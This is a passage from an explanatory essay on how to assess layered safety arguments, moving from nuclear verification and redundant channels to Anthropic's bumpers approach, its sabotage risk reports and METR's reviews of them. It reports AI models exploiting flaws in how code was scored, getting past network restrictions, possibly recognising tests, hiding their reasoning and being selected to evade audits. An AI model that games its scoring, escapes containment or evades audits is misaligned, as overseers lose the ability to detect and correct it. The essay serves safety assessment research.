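This happens because passing verification is evidence that the specification is wrong. In this example, almost no system is free of faults, so a system checked against a correct specification passes less than 1 per cent of the time, while every system passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong. For a reader who has already seen the test results, a pass raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, which makes the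 10,006 successful tests worthless as evidence.

The same thing could happen with an AI filter. Suppose the filter has a 50% chance of being sound, and two tests of it share a grading model. That model has a 1 in 200 chance of being broken and marking every answer harmless.

- A sound filter always passes the first test, and an unsound one passes it once in 1,000 times. A pass on this test alone raises confidence in the filter from 50 to 99.4 per cent.
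- The second test is so hard that a sound filter gets a perfect score only 2 per cent of the time, and an unsound one never does. A perfect score on this test alone raises confidence to 83 per cent.

After both passes, confidence is 83 per cent, far below its level after the first test. The perfect score on the hard test raised the chance that the grader is broken to one in three. A careful developer would then test the grader on answers known to be harmful.

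Littlewood and Wright do not claim that experts who assess real systems hold beliefs like these. Some of their numbers look unrealistic, such as the starting confidence of 99.97 per cent that the specification is correct. In another of their cases, the second leg helps as people would hope, with each leg alone leaving 12 per cent doubt and the two together leaving 4.5 per cent. They could not find a case in which adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. So the effect is probably uncommon, but it is a reason to be suspicious of results better than even a safe system should produce.

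### A channel that may be perfect

Two complex channels in a redundant system tend to fail on the same hard cases, so we can't simply multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for systems like Sizewell B's, in which one channel (A) is complex and the other (B) is simple. They ask how likely it is that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, rather than how often it fails.

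If A succeeds, the system is safe. If B is perfect, the system is also safe, whatever A does. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst for that case, namely that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on that demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is one chance in 100 that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

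This calculation requires A's failure on a given demand to be independent of B's being imperfect, but it does not require the two channels to fail independently. The requirement holds when the two probabilities are known, because B's imperfection is the same on every demand and so gives no information about whether A fails on a particular one.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and here dependence can return. An assessor who sees A fail more often than expected may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the problem well or badly:

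| | A's failure rate | Chance that B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood well | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 in 100,000 |
| Understood badly | 19 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 3.61 in 100,000 |
| Average | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.81 in 100,000 |

The averages are the same as before, but the bound is nearly twice as high, so the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers must also be independent.

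Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause faults. With the same two channels, the system then fails on at most about two demands in 100,000. If each probability were only 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000.

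One of the paper's cases shows how a common cause can defeat redundant equipment. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The aircraft had two computers for controlling the fuel pumps and used whichever one it rated healthier. The one it selected had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed. The flawed health check therefore left the faulty computer in control and kept both the other computer and the separate device from helping. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

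Few AI safeguards are candidates for perfection. A filter that is a language model isn't one, because its developer expects it to miss some requests. A much simpler safeguard, such as the physical absence of a network connection, might be, although its perfection would cover only one route to harm. A claim of perfection would also need a different kind of evidence from a test score. Littlewood and Rushby have in mind a very simple design, a formal proof and thorough analysis, and a single failure in the final testing would refute the claim. The network restrictions that OpenAI's models got past in 2026 evidently did not meet this standard.

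A second channel can also cause more false alarms. Either channel at Sizewell B can shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong, and a second filter on an AI model can block harmless requests that the first would have let through.

### Bumpers instead of proof

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Samuel Bowman argues for relying on many imperfect checks instead of one near-perfect argument. Bumpers are the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman expects early human-level AI systems to arrive before anyone understands alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at it will succeed, so he proposes that developers focus on catching and correcting misaligned models.

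The developer trains a model and audits it at several points with many methods at once, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of the model's internal workings. If an audit produces a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once the warning signs stop, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. Bowman gives Claude 3.7 as an early example. Tests of partly trained versions showed that the model was exploiting flaws in how code tasks were scored, and Anthropic reduced the problem by adjusting its training.

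Bowman writes that the bumpers approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He considers no single method reliable enough alone, but expects about six good ones together to catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human ability. He claims that bumpers are the easiest way to reach most plausible levels of confidence in the near future, but does not say how confident a developer should be before release.

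The audits before release are assessments, and a model that fails any one of them is sent back, so it must pass all of them in a single round. If each of six audits misses a misaligned model 30 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, all six miss it 0.07 per cent of the time. With only two audits, both miss it 9 per cent of the time.

The weakness of this approach, as Bowman acknowledges, is that repeatedly retraining a model until the warnings stop may select for one that evades the audits. He thinks a handful of rounds could be enough for failure with only two or three bumpers, but thousands might do no meaningful damage with a full set of excellent ones.

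Invented numbers support the first half of this more than the second. Suppose every retrained version is still misaligned and each audit still misses 30 per cent of misaligned models. After five rounds, the chance that a misaligned version has passed every audit in some round is 38 per cent with two audits and 0.4 per cent with six. After 1,000 rounds, the chance with six audits is 52 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent, each audit could miss no more than about 19 per cent of misaligned models, even with independent misses. If selection raised each audit's miss rate from 30 to 60 per cent, six audits would miss a misaligned model 4.7 per cent of the time in a single round, 64 times as often as before.

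Bowman wants red teams to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the whole set of bumpers. A success would show that the set is inadequate, but he says a failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because the red team would have left many possible misaligned models untested. He also expects the approach to weaken once models are far better than people at reasoning about safety.

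This is a reasonable plan for research under time pressure, and it is explicit about what it gives up. But a safety case based on it would lack its central number, because nobody has measured how often the bumpers fail together.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) combines general arguments with a separate analysis of particular dangers to assess whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions of its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic sent a draft to outside reviewers on 20 August 2025 and finalised the report on 26 October. The summary puts the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues call this a risk report instead of a safety case because it estimates the existing risk without arguing that the risk meets a level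 fixed in advance. Anthropic (2025) adds that nothing under its safety policy yet depended on the report.

The argument has two layers. One consists of three general claims about the model:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

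The other layer covers nine pathways to catastrophe, ranging from poor work on safety research and corrupted training data for future models to sabotage of decisions in major governments. Bowman and colleagues find the general claims reassuring for most pathways but not sufficient on their own, so they also analyse each pathway separately, including the factors that reduce its risk.

The argument's structure is therefore mixed. It is conjunctive across the nine pathways, because all of them must be low in risk, but several lines of argument support the conclusion about each one. It also relies on the premise that low risk on the nine pathways means low risk of sabotage overall.

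Because the general claims support all nine conclusions, a mistake in any one of these claims weakens all nine conclusions. Suppose each pathway carries a risk of 0.1 per cent if the general claims hold and 1 per cent if one of them fails. The total risk is then at most 0.9 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a general claim fails, the expected total is at most 1.71 per cent, and more than half of that comes from the case in which the claim fails.

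### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot with access to the unredacted text and other unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the overall conclusion, the linking premise and the conclusion about each of the nine pathways. It accepts the first general claim and "mostly" agrees with the other two.

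METR questions the scope of the second claim. Anthropic did not say how complex a task has to be before the model can no longer hide what it is doing, and METR thinks the claim may not cover simple reasoning about bad goals or about whether a test is under way. That doubt also affects the third claim, which relies heavily on Anthropic's alignment assessment. If the model could recognise tests without visible reasoning, the assessment might have missed something. METR also found it unclear how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotage on two of the pathways.

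The three general claims are not independent. Anthropic defends the second partly by appeal to the first, and the evidence for the third is weaker if the second is too broad. METR still considered dangerous hidden misalignment unlikely, citing experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. That conclusion therefore depends in large part on the model's limited abilities, which will provide less support as models improve.

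Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. During the review, the number of significant issues on METR's list fell from six to three.

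### From nine pathways to eight

The report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, covers eight pathways, according to METR (2026). The general claims changed too. The first two in the pilot were about what the model was unable to do, while the first two in the sabotage chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concern prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models, and the alignment assessment.

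This puts more weight on the kind of evidence METR had doubted. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) again agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible. However, it finds several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It disagrees mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment is. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspects there may be more.

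METR adds that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Nobody deciding whether to release the model could have used this argument. Weeks without a major incident are also weak evidence about rare harms. If a model had a 50 per cent chance of causing a major incident within a year, and the risk was steady over that year, it would still have about a 95 per cent chance of getting through its first four weeks without one.

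Anthropic's August 2026 report keeps the basic structure, with eight pathways for misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes it as a 186-page document with three threat models: misalignment (the most formal), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four, apparently because it treats known and new weapons separately. The misalignment rating rose to "low", a bigger change than those made to the design.

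### Removing one line at a time

METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A developer can identify such evidence by removing each line of argument in turn and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

Suppose a developer makes three claims about a model, any one of which, if true, would mean the model is safe. The inability claim has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the trustworthiness claim 10 per cent and the containment claim 30 per cent. The developer will accept a 5 per cent chance that all three are false. The middle column of the table treats the claims as independent. The last column adds a 5 per cent chance that the model behaves differently in tests, in which case the claims about inability and trustworthiness are both false.

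| Claim removed | Chance that no remaining claim is true | The same, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Inability | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Trustworthiness | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Containment | 2.0% | 6.9% |

If the claims are independent, the case holds without containment, but it fails once the developer allows for the shared assumption, because containment is the only claim that does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. Before removing a line of argument to test the case, the developer therefore has to name the assumptions that the lines share. Otherwise the case will look more redundant than it is.

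A case that fails the test may still be sound, because one very strong line of argument can be enough. Its author should then present it as one main argument with supporting evidence. Anthropic's August grades suggest a case of this kind, since they rely more on the absence of misalignment than on containing it.

When several lines of evidence support one claim, removing a line means working out what a reader would believe without it. If removing a favourable line raises confidence, as in Littlewood and Wright's example, the developer should check the instruments that the lines share.

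The developer should also state how much confidence each line of argument would give on its own. In the pilot report, Anthropic cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into ignoring its instructions as one sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable. If the developer only lists its supporting points, readers may mistake weak evidence like this for a real reason for confidence.
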